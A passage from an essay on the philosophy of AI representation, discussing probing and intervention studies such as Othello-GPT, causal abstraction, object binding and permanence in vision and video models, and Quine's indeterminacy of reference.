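The same step often works for countries with quite different names, not just for Poland, so the models likely use a general relation between the states for countries and the states for capitals rather than a trick for producing one word. The failures suggest that the step is only part of the mechanism. The experiment does not show whether the relation reflects geography or word statistics, since the two agree for all of these examples.

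### Othello-GPT

The most closely studied case combines probes with interventions in a setting where researchers know exactly how the data were generated. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on records of Othello games. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing who holds each square, and a single move can change who holds several squares.

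The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "E6". It had a separate code for each of the 60 squares on which players can place discs, but no description of the grid, the colours of the discs or the rules. Its only task was to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained model.

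Memorising games could not explain this. The researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves. When they tested it on games with any of the four openings, it still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47 per cent of squares. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, hardly better than the 27 per cent or so on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong for only 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer, but for at least 25 per cent on an untrained network, which shows that they could not simply compute the board from the moves on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

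They were right that the model contained the information, but its form was simpler than they thought. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the perspective of the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also from 2023, found that such probes classified 91 per cent of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.5 per cent in the deepest layers. The probes worked even on a model with only one layer.

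A simple example shows why the original linear probes failed. Suppose the model has one number for square E6, which is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc that stays on E6 then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's turn. A linear probe for colour cannot reverse the meaning of that number depending on whose turn it is, but a nonlinear one can. The size of the error fits this explanation. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed each disc's colour would be wrong on half of the 47 per cent of squares that hold discs. That gives an error rate of 23.5 per cent, which is close to that of the linear probes.

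The interventions supported both findings. Li and colleagues chose one square to change in a game position, for example from white to black. They then adjusted the model's activations step by step, without changing its connections, until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. If the model used this information, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions missed a legal move or included an illegal one an average of 0.12 times, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions when judged against the same altered boards. A random disturbance might have made the predictions worse, but it is unlikely to have made them correct for a different board.

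They repeated the test with 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, and the average was only 0.06 errors. Such positions never appeared in training, so the model cannot have memorised what to do in them. When the researchers changed a square in an early layer, the next layer sometimes restored it from the unchanged record of earlier moves, so they repeated the change in each of the following layers.

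Once Nanda and colleagues had found the simpler code, they could control the model by adding vectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how pushing an empty square's representation in the "mine" direction made the model predict moves as if the current player held that square. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that a move has just flipped. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), these and later studies suggest that the model first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves.

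### What the Othello experiments settled

Othello-GPT was trained on lists of moves, but it learned more than which moves tend to follow which. It has internal states that correspond to the squares of a board, and changing those states changes its predictions in the way the rules of Othello require. The model therefore uses the correspondence when it makes predictions. This is about as clear an example of an exploited correspondence as anyone has found in a language model.

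Accurate prediction alone would not have shown this. If two positions allow the same moves, a model can predict the next move equally well without distinguishing them, even though they may lead to different games later. Near the end of a game, there may be more than one way to work out the legal moves, and Nanda and colleagues found hints that the model has several circuits for doing so. So a model could predict well in one phase of the game while making little use of the board state that the probes detect.

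The state could represent a disc as "mine" or as black. Someone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so both probes detect the same facts. But the "mine" direction keeps its meaning from turn to turn and also works in interventions. The legality of a move also depends on which discs belong to the player who is moving, whatever their colour. "Mine" is therefore the better account of what later processing uses. A critic could still say that the state and the information about whose turn it is together represent colour, just as a clock's hands and the time zone together represent the time in Greenwich.

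The experiments leave much more doubt about what the "board" is. A program generated the 20 million games by choosing random legal moves, without physical discs. Suppose someone invented a game with 64 lamps that switch between red and green by the same rules. Its records would be identical to the Othello records, so training on them would produce the same model. Every probe and intervention would give the same result, but researchers would report that the model represents lamps. As with the rearrangement of cups and lamps in the toy layer, something outside the model has to favour one description. The obvious candidate is the origin of the records, but then probes and interventions are not enough to establish what the model represents.

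It is also unclear whether the model represents the board spatially. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for different squares. The directions for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, and together the directions roughly formed a grid. However, an untrained model gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so some of this structure may come from the probes and the order of moves.

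### Information, use and error

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for when a language model's state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Williams notes that Harding tests for use by changing the state and looking at the effects.

Othello-GPT does well by these criteria. The probes, compared with their untrained baseline, provide evidence that the model's internal state carries information about the board, and the interventions provide evidence that the model uses it. The interventions also produce something that looks like misrepresentation. After the researchers change the internal state for square E6, it indicates a black disc where the moves so far have put a white one, and the model then predicts moves that are illegal in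 the actual game. The false state explains these predictions in the same way that a rat's false sense of its position explains why it misses the food.

But researchers created that error themselves. The rare cases where the model predicts an illegal move on its own would be more convincing. If the probe decodes the wrong board only in those cases, and correcting the internal state corrects the prediction, then the model has made a mistake about the board. If the probe decodes the right board, the error comes from later processing. Researchers could run the same test on a vision model that labels a bowl as a cup.

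Harding's criteria also expose weaknesses in particular methods. Williams and colleagues mention her criticism of Iterative Null Space Projection, which repeatedly removes the directions from which a linear probe can read a property. A drop in the model's performance may suggest that it was using the property, but Harding argues that the method cannot distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one. For example, if nearly all the cups in the photographs are glazed, the directions that carry information about cups also carry information about glaze, so the model could have been using either property.

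The criteria are also demanding, because the model has to use the state's information about the specific property in question, and changing the state alters its information about every other property too. We can make an intervention more specific by working out what should follow from each hypothesis, as in the Othello experiments. But the predictions are often the same for cups and things that merely look like cups, because a model that only has to name objects treats both the same way.

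### From features to propositions

A feature for "cup" is at most a representation of a kind of thing. It cannot be true or false until it is combined with something else, as in "there is a cup on the table". David Chalmers (2025) has argued for propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of propositions and the systems' attitudes towards them. Williams and colleagues report his point that talk of "features" hides such differences. A state might represent an object, a property, a relation or an entire fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A system that represents a house on fire could be recording that the house is burning or aiming to set it alight.

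Othello-GPT's states are closer to propositions than most features are. The direction for "E6 is mine" represents a specific claim about one square, which is true or false at each point in the game. The model uses this state to compute the legal moves, so the state functions as a record of the current board. A different state with the same propositional content could function as a goal, and one might look for such states in the version trained on championship games, whose players wanted to win. Li and colleagues found that that version's predictions depended on many more squares than legality requires, which is consistent with its having learned something about strategy but does not show that it has goals.

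Attempts to find beliefs in ordinary language models have run into the same problems as other probes. In 2023 two groups trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and one group described this as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes worked less well on new kinds of statement. They also objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with more varied statements and with interventions. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for belief and suggested that a state can meet them to varying degrees.

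Perceiving a cup seems to involve taking a cup to be present, as well as having a state that cups activate. A vision model that outputs "cup" may do something similar, but we cannot tell from the output whether an earlier state already represents that a cup is present or only that some of a cup's usual properties are.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Another problem with interventions is that they depend on how we match parts of the network with parts of an explanation. In a common framework called causal abstraction, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing the network has the same effects as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this condition is trivial if the matching can be as complicated as we like.

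In one of their examples, a language model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers run it on a second sentence in which the giver is mentioned first. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly records the giver's position into the model's run on the original sentence. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". The share of such swaps that have the predicted effect is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

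The relevant information may be spread across many units, so researchers first use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into another list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. They swap those numbers and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to rotating activation space. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

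They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task then fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that some activation pattern in each layer leads to each possible output. If every input produces its own pattern, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern. The map can then make every swap produce a pattern that leads the network to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm's steps, the algorithm can fit a network that solves the task in a completely different way.

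This matters in practice too. Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models of several sizes, from 31 million to 410 million adjustable connections. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size with random connections, although those models could not do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm also fitted them after training, if less closely. With linear maps, the fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance and became nearly perfect only for the largest model once it was fully trained.

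*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares this result with older arguments by Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that, on a naive view of computation, a physical system carries out far too many computations. Philosophers generally assumed that stricter causal requirements would solve the problem. Chalmers, for example, required each component of a computational state to correspond to a component of the physical system. Sutter's maps meet a causal requirement of a sort, since the researchers change the network and observe the effects, but the trivial matches remain. Newman's objection therefore applies even when researchers can intervene as well as observe.

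### Restricting the maps

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. This resembles Lewis's proposal that only natural relations count, but it has a more definite justification in a network. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums of the current layer's activations, so a linear map picks out information that the network could use in a single step, while an elaborate map may pick out something that no part of the network could use.

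Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma, however. There is good evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps may miss it. Researchers who allow more complicated maps have no principled way to decide how complicated is too complicated. Even the fit of linear maps was sometimes better than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the relevant information linearly.

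Testing on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of recording who gave what to whom. But the new cases must differ in the right way, because the same kind of map did work on new sentences with familiar names.

The Othello results survive these objections fairly well. The flexible probes failed on an untrained network, and the later probes and interventions were linear. The interventions also worked on boards that could never have occurred in training. A map that had merely memorised the answers would have been very unlikely to pass all of these tests. But researchers can misdescribe a model's code even when their probes are accurate and their interventions work. They originally concluded that the Othello code was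 nonlinear because they had described the state in terms of colours, when the model used a simpler distinction.

Othello is also easier to study this way than photographs are, because a short program can compute the true state of every square and the rules determine what should follow from any change. Researchers could therefore tell when they had found the right variables. Nobody has a complete list of the properties that might matter in a photograph of a kitchen, or a rule for how a model's answer should change if the cup were slightly less like a cup. A researcher who finds a "cup" direction in a vision model can rule out only the rival descriptions of it that she thinks of.

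## Whether a model divides the scene into the same objects

Some rival descriptions of a state are easy to overlook because they agree about which animal is in the picture and differ only about where one thing ends and another begins. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached parts of it, such as its ears, and a temporal stage of it, meaning a brief slice of its life. Whatever prompts the local to say "gavagai" therefore fits all three translations. *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference* reports Quine's view that no behavioural evidence would favour "rabbit" over the other two.

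Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would suggest that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits rather than parts. But she would first need to know which local word means "same". The encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that she cannot ask such questions until she has translated the words the language uses to refer to things, which is what she is trying to do. If the word she takes for "same" means "belongs to the same animal as", she would hear "yes" even if "gavagai" referred to parts.

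The same problem arises for a vision model that outputs "rabbit". Every photograph of a rabbit also shows rabbit parts and a rabbit stage. A simple classifier outputs the same label for one rabbit as for three, so it may even respond to rabbit as we respond to water, as something present in the scene that need not come in separate items. Looking at what causes the model's outputs ruled out an interpretation that swaps cups and lamps, but it helps much less here because, as Robert Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again*, all of Quine's candidates are in and around the places where we would expect to find rabbits.

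### Abilities that seem to need whole objects

One reply is that words combine, and some combinations count against the rival translations. In 1975 the philosopher Gareth Evans asked what "white" would apply to if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts. If "white" applies to white things, then "white rabbit" is true of a brown rabbit's white foot. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, it doesn't apply to white houses. If it applies to parts of any white thing, it works for houses, but the brown rabbit's foot is itself a white thing, so the first problem returns. Jerry Fodor added a similar case in 1993. The tip of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear, so "rabbit" and "ear" would seem to apply to the same thing.

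Evans conceded that he hadn't ruled out every rival scheme. Robert Williams develops such schemes in enough detail to test them against these objections, including rules for tense and for talk about what is possible. A rival scheme can also adjust every word at once. Richard (1997) describes how "Katz" could refer to undetached cat parts in German, with matching changes to other words, while every sentence kept its truth value. Putnam's rearrangement uses the same method, with cherries instead of cat parts.

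Evans also held that a word should apply to the objects whose boundaries in space and time its speakers are sensitive to. This idea extends to systems without language. To be sensitive to a rabbit's boundaries, a system would have to separate the rabbit from the grass, attribute the rabbit's colour to the rabbit and not to the fence, follow it as it moves, and expect it to still exist when it runs behind something.

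Tyler Burge requires less in his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*. According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that a perceiver attributes properties to objects around it, and needs neither language nor any grasp of what makes an object the thing it is. Perceptual constancies are central to his account. An example is seeing a rabbit as the same size while it runs away and its image on the retina shrinks. Critics doubt that constancies are sufficient for perception, but constancies do provide a test. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 2025 that models handling both images and text lack reliable constancy.

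### What infants expect of objects

If Burge is right, creatures without language can perceive objects. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have studied which principles infants use to perceive them.

| Principle | What an infant expects | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | An object moves as one connected whole | Group the parts of an object together, and keep them apart from similar neighbours |
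| Continuity | An object continues to exist and moves along an unbroken path, even when hidden | Predict that it is behind the screen, and where it will come out |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through each other | Predict that a ball will stop at a gap too small for it |
| Contact | Inanimate objects change each other's motion only by touching | Predict that a resting ball will stay put until something hits it |

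Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at events that break a principle. In a 1985 study by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, five-month-olds saw a screen swing up and hide a box. They looked longer when the screen kept swinging through the space where the box should have stopped it. In an earlier study, Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block while its two ends moved together. When the block was gone, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had expected a single object.

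These principles distinguish a rabbit from most of its undetached parts. The left half of a rabbit cannot hop away from the right half, so a system that expected the halves to move independently would divide the scene differently from us. Comparable tests on machines check whether a network encodes which parts of a picture belong together, whether it keeps the features of different objects separate, and whether its predictions include objects that have gone out of sight.

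### Parts of a picture that belong together

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and computes activations for each one. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether these activations encode that two patches belong to the same object. They used photographs in which people had outlined the objects, cut each photograph into 1,369 patches, and trained a probe on pairs of patches. The probe turns each patch's activations into a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. It then adds some of the products and subtracts the others, and predicts that the patches belong to the same object if the total is high.

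The probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs on the large version of DINOv2, where always answering "different" would be right for 72.6 per cent. It reached 82.9 per cent on CLIP but only 76.3 per cent on MAE, a network of similar design trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The ability therefore depends on training, not just on design.

Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe increasingly distinguished the individual cars, but in later layers it grouped patches by kind and treated patches from different red cars as the same object. A researcher who examined only the last layer might conclude that the network had never distinguished the cars.

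Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by taking the component of each patch's activations that the probe relies on and shuffling it among the patches. The overlap between the real outlines of individual objects and those read off the activations fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the network did worse at the task it had been trained on. This suggests that the component matters, but shuffling it may also destroy other information. The drop would be more informative if compared with the effect of shuffling an unrelated component of the same size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that grouping patches into objects causes better performance.

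The signal is also less like a representation of whole objects than the 90 per cent suggests. Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate P that two patches of one object belong together depends on the distance d between them, and fitted the formula

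P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks as the patches get further apart, and c is the level that remains at any distance. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the estimate fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart, with λ at about 5.5 patches and c at about 0.43. So for distant parts of a large object, the estimated probability that they belonged together was below one half. The probe correctly classified 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs on the smallest objects and 61.6 per cent on the largest. It was also about 12 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds, and similarity between the patches explained only about half of that gap.

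This differs from how we divide the scene. A rabbit that fills the photograph would be a set of overlapping neighbourhoods, in which the nose is grouped with the cheek and the cheek with the ear, but the nose and the tail are linked only weakly. Singal worked alone, and the exact distances vary with the probe, but the decline appeared with three kinds of probe and in two collections of photographs.

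Singal also found that the probe grouped a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with the rest of the mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole with each other. This doesn't rule out undetached parts, because the probe was trained on outlines that people drew around whole objects, so it will find whole objects wherever the activations contain enough information to do so. A probe trained on outlines of handles and ears might succeed too. To find out which grouping the network itself relies on, researchers would have to remove each kind of information separately and compare the effects.

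### Keeping features together and counting items

A picture of a red circle and a blue square has the same four features as a picture of a blue circle and a red square. A system that detects red, blue, a circle and a square still has to work out which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People sometimes get it wrong when they have to process a picture quickly. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes Anne Treisman's explanation, that people combine features correctly by attending to one location at a time. Most vision-language models process all the patches of an image in parallel, so we might expect them to make similar mistakes.

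*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites work by Campbell and colleagues in which a vision-language model described scenes less accurately when the objects shared more features. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. They compared its activations for coloured shapes with two idealised patterns. In the first, objects that share a colour or a shape have partly similar states, and in the second, each combination of colour and shape has its own state. The similarities between the model's activations correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and at 0.63 with the second. When the model had to find a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that were green or were Ts.

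The researchers then trained models to output the coordinates of objects one at a time before answering, and report that this eliminated the binding errors. In Molmo, which was already trained to do this, they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later object in the sequence. The model then continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model did not start counting again from there. So it appears to keep a record of which objects it has covered, and such a record is useful only to a system that treats them as separate.

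Counting is directly relevant to Quine's example because one rabbit has many undetached parts. A model that outputs "three" for three rabbits, over many different pictures, is at least not counting parts. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on pictures of black dots and on photographs. In one condition, the models placed a numbered tag on each object, and the researchers checked every tag against the true positions. The table shows results for six of the models. The first column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's direct answers were exactly right at least 80 per cent of the time. The last three columns give figures per 100 objects.

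| Model | Dots counted reliably | Exact on photographs of 8 to 80 objects | Objects missed | Tagged twice | Tags on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 25% | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 |
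| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 |

Some of these ranges are very uncertain, and Grok 4.20's could be anywhere from 3 to 20. A model that points inaccurately will also seem to miss objects and tag empty space, even if it has picked out the objects correctly. GPT-5 mini's tags landed about 25 times further from their objects than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, so Gemini's misses are better evidence that it overlooked something. Another test reversed the order in which a model went through the objects, which should not change the total. The reversal made almost no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a smaller Qwen model changed its answer far more often than when it repeated the task in the same order.

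Separate black dots on a white background hardly test whether a model can find boundaries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes harder cases, such as counting tangled loops, which requires tracing each line to see where one loop ends. Six leading models were each given five such pictures and got none right, while three people got them all right. Over all 85 problems, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent and people solved 96.1 per cent. A person who can name a loop can usually follow one, but these models can name loops without being able to follow them. Newer models may do better.

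A model's answers about the same items may also be inconsistent. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), twelve models counted how often each colour occurred in an object and, separately, named its most frequent colours. The two answers agreed for only 21.6 per cent of the objects, though this was above the 2.4 per cent expected by chance. We would expect much more agreement if a model used one set of items to answer both questions, even if it had miscounted them.

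### Objects that go out of sight

Whether a system represents objects as persisting matters for the other half of Quine's example, the temporal stages of a rabbit. A system that registers only what is visible at each moment has no basis for predicting that a rabbit will come out from behind a fence. In 2025 Bordes and colleagues reported that two video models, V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, scored 87.2 and 85.4 per cent on a benchmark of physically possible and impossible videos. A model passes an item if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, much as infants look longer at impossible events.

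*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether such a score means that the model keeps track of hidden objects. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns visible parts of a video into activations, and a predictor, which fills in the activations for hidden parts. The researchers hid the path of a moving ball and compared the predictor's output with the encoder's activations for two complete videos, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished. Just after the ball disappeared from view, the prediction from one version of the model was closer to the video with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes. 0.27 seconds later, this was true in none of them.

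The encoder retained the information: a probe could read from its activations whether a visible ball was present and, for 3.5 seconds after a box closed, what was inside it, with at least 91 per cent accuracy. When the researchers applied the same probe to the predictor's output half a second after the box had closed, it found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes. The predictor thus had access to information about the ball but made very little use of it. The result depends partly on the test, because the same version of the model continued to represent the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, as in its training.

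After 3,000 steps of extra training on scenes with balls and boxes, the predictor kept the ball in the box in 100 per cent of scenes, up from at most 17 per cent, and its benchmark score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But training without hidden contents raised the score just as much, and training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame still raised it to 88.7 per cent. A model can therefore improve on this benchmark by training on scenes in which nothing persists. Prediction error is also an uncertain measure of surprise. When Xie and Alanwar used films of objects vanishing from closed hands, the errors followed the amount of motion, not the moments that people found surprising.

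Cosmos had a different weakness. It predicted that a ball would remain in a stationary box, but not in a box that had moved. We would expect this if Cosmos stored the ball's location but did not represent the ball as moving with its container.

Models that generate video make visible mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 of them the first half of an animation and asked for the rest. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four at the other end. When a turntable carried a ball hidden under a cup round to the back, Seedance 2.5 showed the cup at the front being lifted. The study ranks models by which of two videos people preferred, so it does not show how often each model fails. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models on scenes in which objects disappear and return, and found none that reliably preserved them. A generated video may be wrong because the model drew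 the objects badly, even though it kept track of them, so V-JEPA 2's internal predictions are more direct evidence of whether a model tracks objects.

### Patterns that people do not notice

A model might also respond to something in the scene that people do not pick out. An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. For instance, a person still sees a rabbit, but the network outputs "cup". In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations contain patterns that do help to predict the label, whereas many researchers had until then considered such errors a simple fault.

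In one experiment, researchers slightly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs much better than chance. It could not have learned this from the visible dogs, since their labels were wrong. It must have used the faint patterns introduced by the alterations, and these patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats.

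Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are real properties that we fail to notice or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. A lens flare is an artefact that comes from the camera and not from the scene, though somebody who knows this can use it to work out where the sun was. If the patterns are real properties of cats, a network that responds to them may be right about something we miss, and its answer should not be called an error. Ang Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures, so they look more like artefacts of one kind of training. But the alterations that Gaziv and colleagues designed with more resistant networks did change what people saw, so some networks differ from human vision more than others.

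Adversarial examples concern which properties a network detects more than where it draws boundaries between objects, but the two are connected. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that made a classifier output "toaster" when it was placed beside a banana. The banana had not changed, so the classifier evidently did not attach its label to the banana in the way we attach "yellow" to it. One could object that a classifier allowed only one label per picture has to choose between the banana and the sticker. A better test would ask the model about each object separately and check whether the sticker changes its answer about the banana.

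### Which descriptions survive

Passing all these tests would rule out several descriptions of a model's "rabbit" state. A model that finds two rabbits where two sit pressed together detects more than the presence of rabbit in the scene. A model that reports a brown rabbit with a white foot, and does so for new combinations of colour and part, does more than list the features in the picture. A model that predicts that a rabbit that went behind a fence will come out at the other end is not limited to what is visible at each moment. No model in these studies passed every test it faced, and the video models' trouble with hidden objects is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that they divide the world as we do.

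Even if a model got a perfect score, we could still interpret its representations as being about undetached parts or temporal stages of rabbits, provided we adjusted the rest of the interpretation. We can read "two rabbits" as "parts that make up two rabbits". We can read the expectation that a rabbit will reappear as an expectation that later rabbit stages will follow the earlier ones in the right way. The stage theory that Robert Williams draws on does something similar, since a stage persists by having counterparts at other times. No further test can exclude such readings, because we derive the predictions for them from our predictions about whole rabbits.

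For the same reason, these readings give us little basis for thinking a model differs from us. They rely on whole rabbits to determine which parts or stages go together, so any system that fits them must be sensitive to the boundaries of rabbits, as Evans required. They also fit people as well as they fit machines. Singal's overlapping neighbourhoods are a more serious alternative because they lead to different groupings on large objects, which an experiment can detect.

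The tests also cannot distinguish rabbits from things shaped like them, just as photographs could not distinguish the cup from the candle. A wax rabbit on wheels, like a real one, moves as a whole, continues to exist behind a fence and cannot pass through it.

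## Which parts of the question are conceptual and which are empirical

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a vision model, on how it was trained, and on the result of any further test, and still disagree about whether it sees a cup. Another experiment would not settle their disagreement, so it is not about an ordinary empirical question.

When two researchers disagree about whether a model sees, one can ask each to name a result that would change her mind. If neither can, the dispute is probably not about the measurements. It may be verbal, because they mean different things by "sees", or they may both mean visual experience and disagree about whether the model has it.

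### Banning the contested word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell these cases apart. He starts from William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everybody agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they distinguish the two meanings, nothing is left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means.

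To find out whether a dispute is verbal, he suggests banning the disputed expression and asking the parties to say what they disagree about without it. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. But if they agree on Pluto's size and orbit and not on whether it is a planet, they will have little left to dispute except how astronomers should use the word. If the parties have rival definitions, they can give each one its own name.

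One researcher might use "seeing a cup" to mean picking it out by the light it reflects (seeing₁), and the other to mean having a visual experience of it (seeing₂). If they agree that the model sees₁ the cup and does not see₂ it, their dispute was verbal. If the second researcher also denies that the model sees₁ the cup, because she thinks it picks out only the glaze, they have an empirical disagreement that the ambiguity of "sees" obscured. Chalmers notes that disputes over whether a creature can see sometimes turn on how its eyes function and sometimes on whether it has visual experience.

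The method has one important exception. People who agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour may still disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If we ban the word "conscious", they can only use near-synonyms, such as "has experiences". Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes and thinks they can be about something real even though nobody can restate them in more basic terms.

Verbal disputes can also have consequences. Chalmers mentions contracts, whose wording determines what people owe each other. If a manufacturer promises that a robot "sees" people in its path, the meaning of "sees" may affect what the manufacturer owes someone the robot hits.

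### Sorting five claims

People who say that a model sees what we see usually rely on one or more of the following claims.

| Claim | What two researchers can still dispute after agreeing on every measurement | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| The model's geometry matches a person's | How high a score counts as a match | Empirical, once they name the measure, the layer and the pictures |
| Such a match is enough for shared content | Whether it is enough | Conceptual |
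| This network meets a stated criterion of content | Nothing, if the criterion is precise | Empirical |
| The network represents cups and not cup-like patches | Whether a state that responds equally to cups and lookalikes is about cups | Mixed |
| The network has visual experience | Whether it does, and whether there is anything left to dispute | Disputed |

A dispute about whether two geometries match is easy to clear up. In the invented example with a cup, a bowl, a lamp and a dog, the similarity between the network and the brain was 0.77 by rank correlation and 0.5 by nearest neighbours. Researchers may disagree about whether to call that a match, but they can drop the word and report both numbers.

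No score can show that a match is enough for shared content, because that claim is about what follows from the scores. Someone who thinks content is a place in a structure and someone who thinks it depends on function could again use two names, and agree that two networks share content₁ but not content₂. But the choice between these meanings is not arbitrary. If the content of a state has to determine when the state is mistaken, the swap of cup and lamp is a reason to think a match is not enough, whatever we call the relations. So a conceptual question can have a right answer, which we find by argument instead of measurement. Chalmers gives the example of the concept of a limit in mathematics. Working it out was progress because mathematicians needed something that could play certain roles, such as defining derivatives, and had to discover what could play them.

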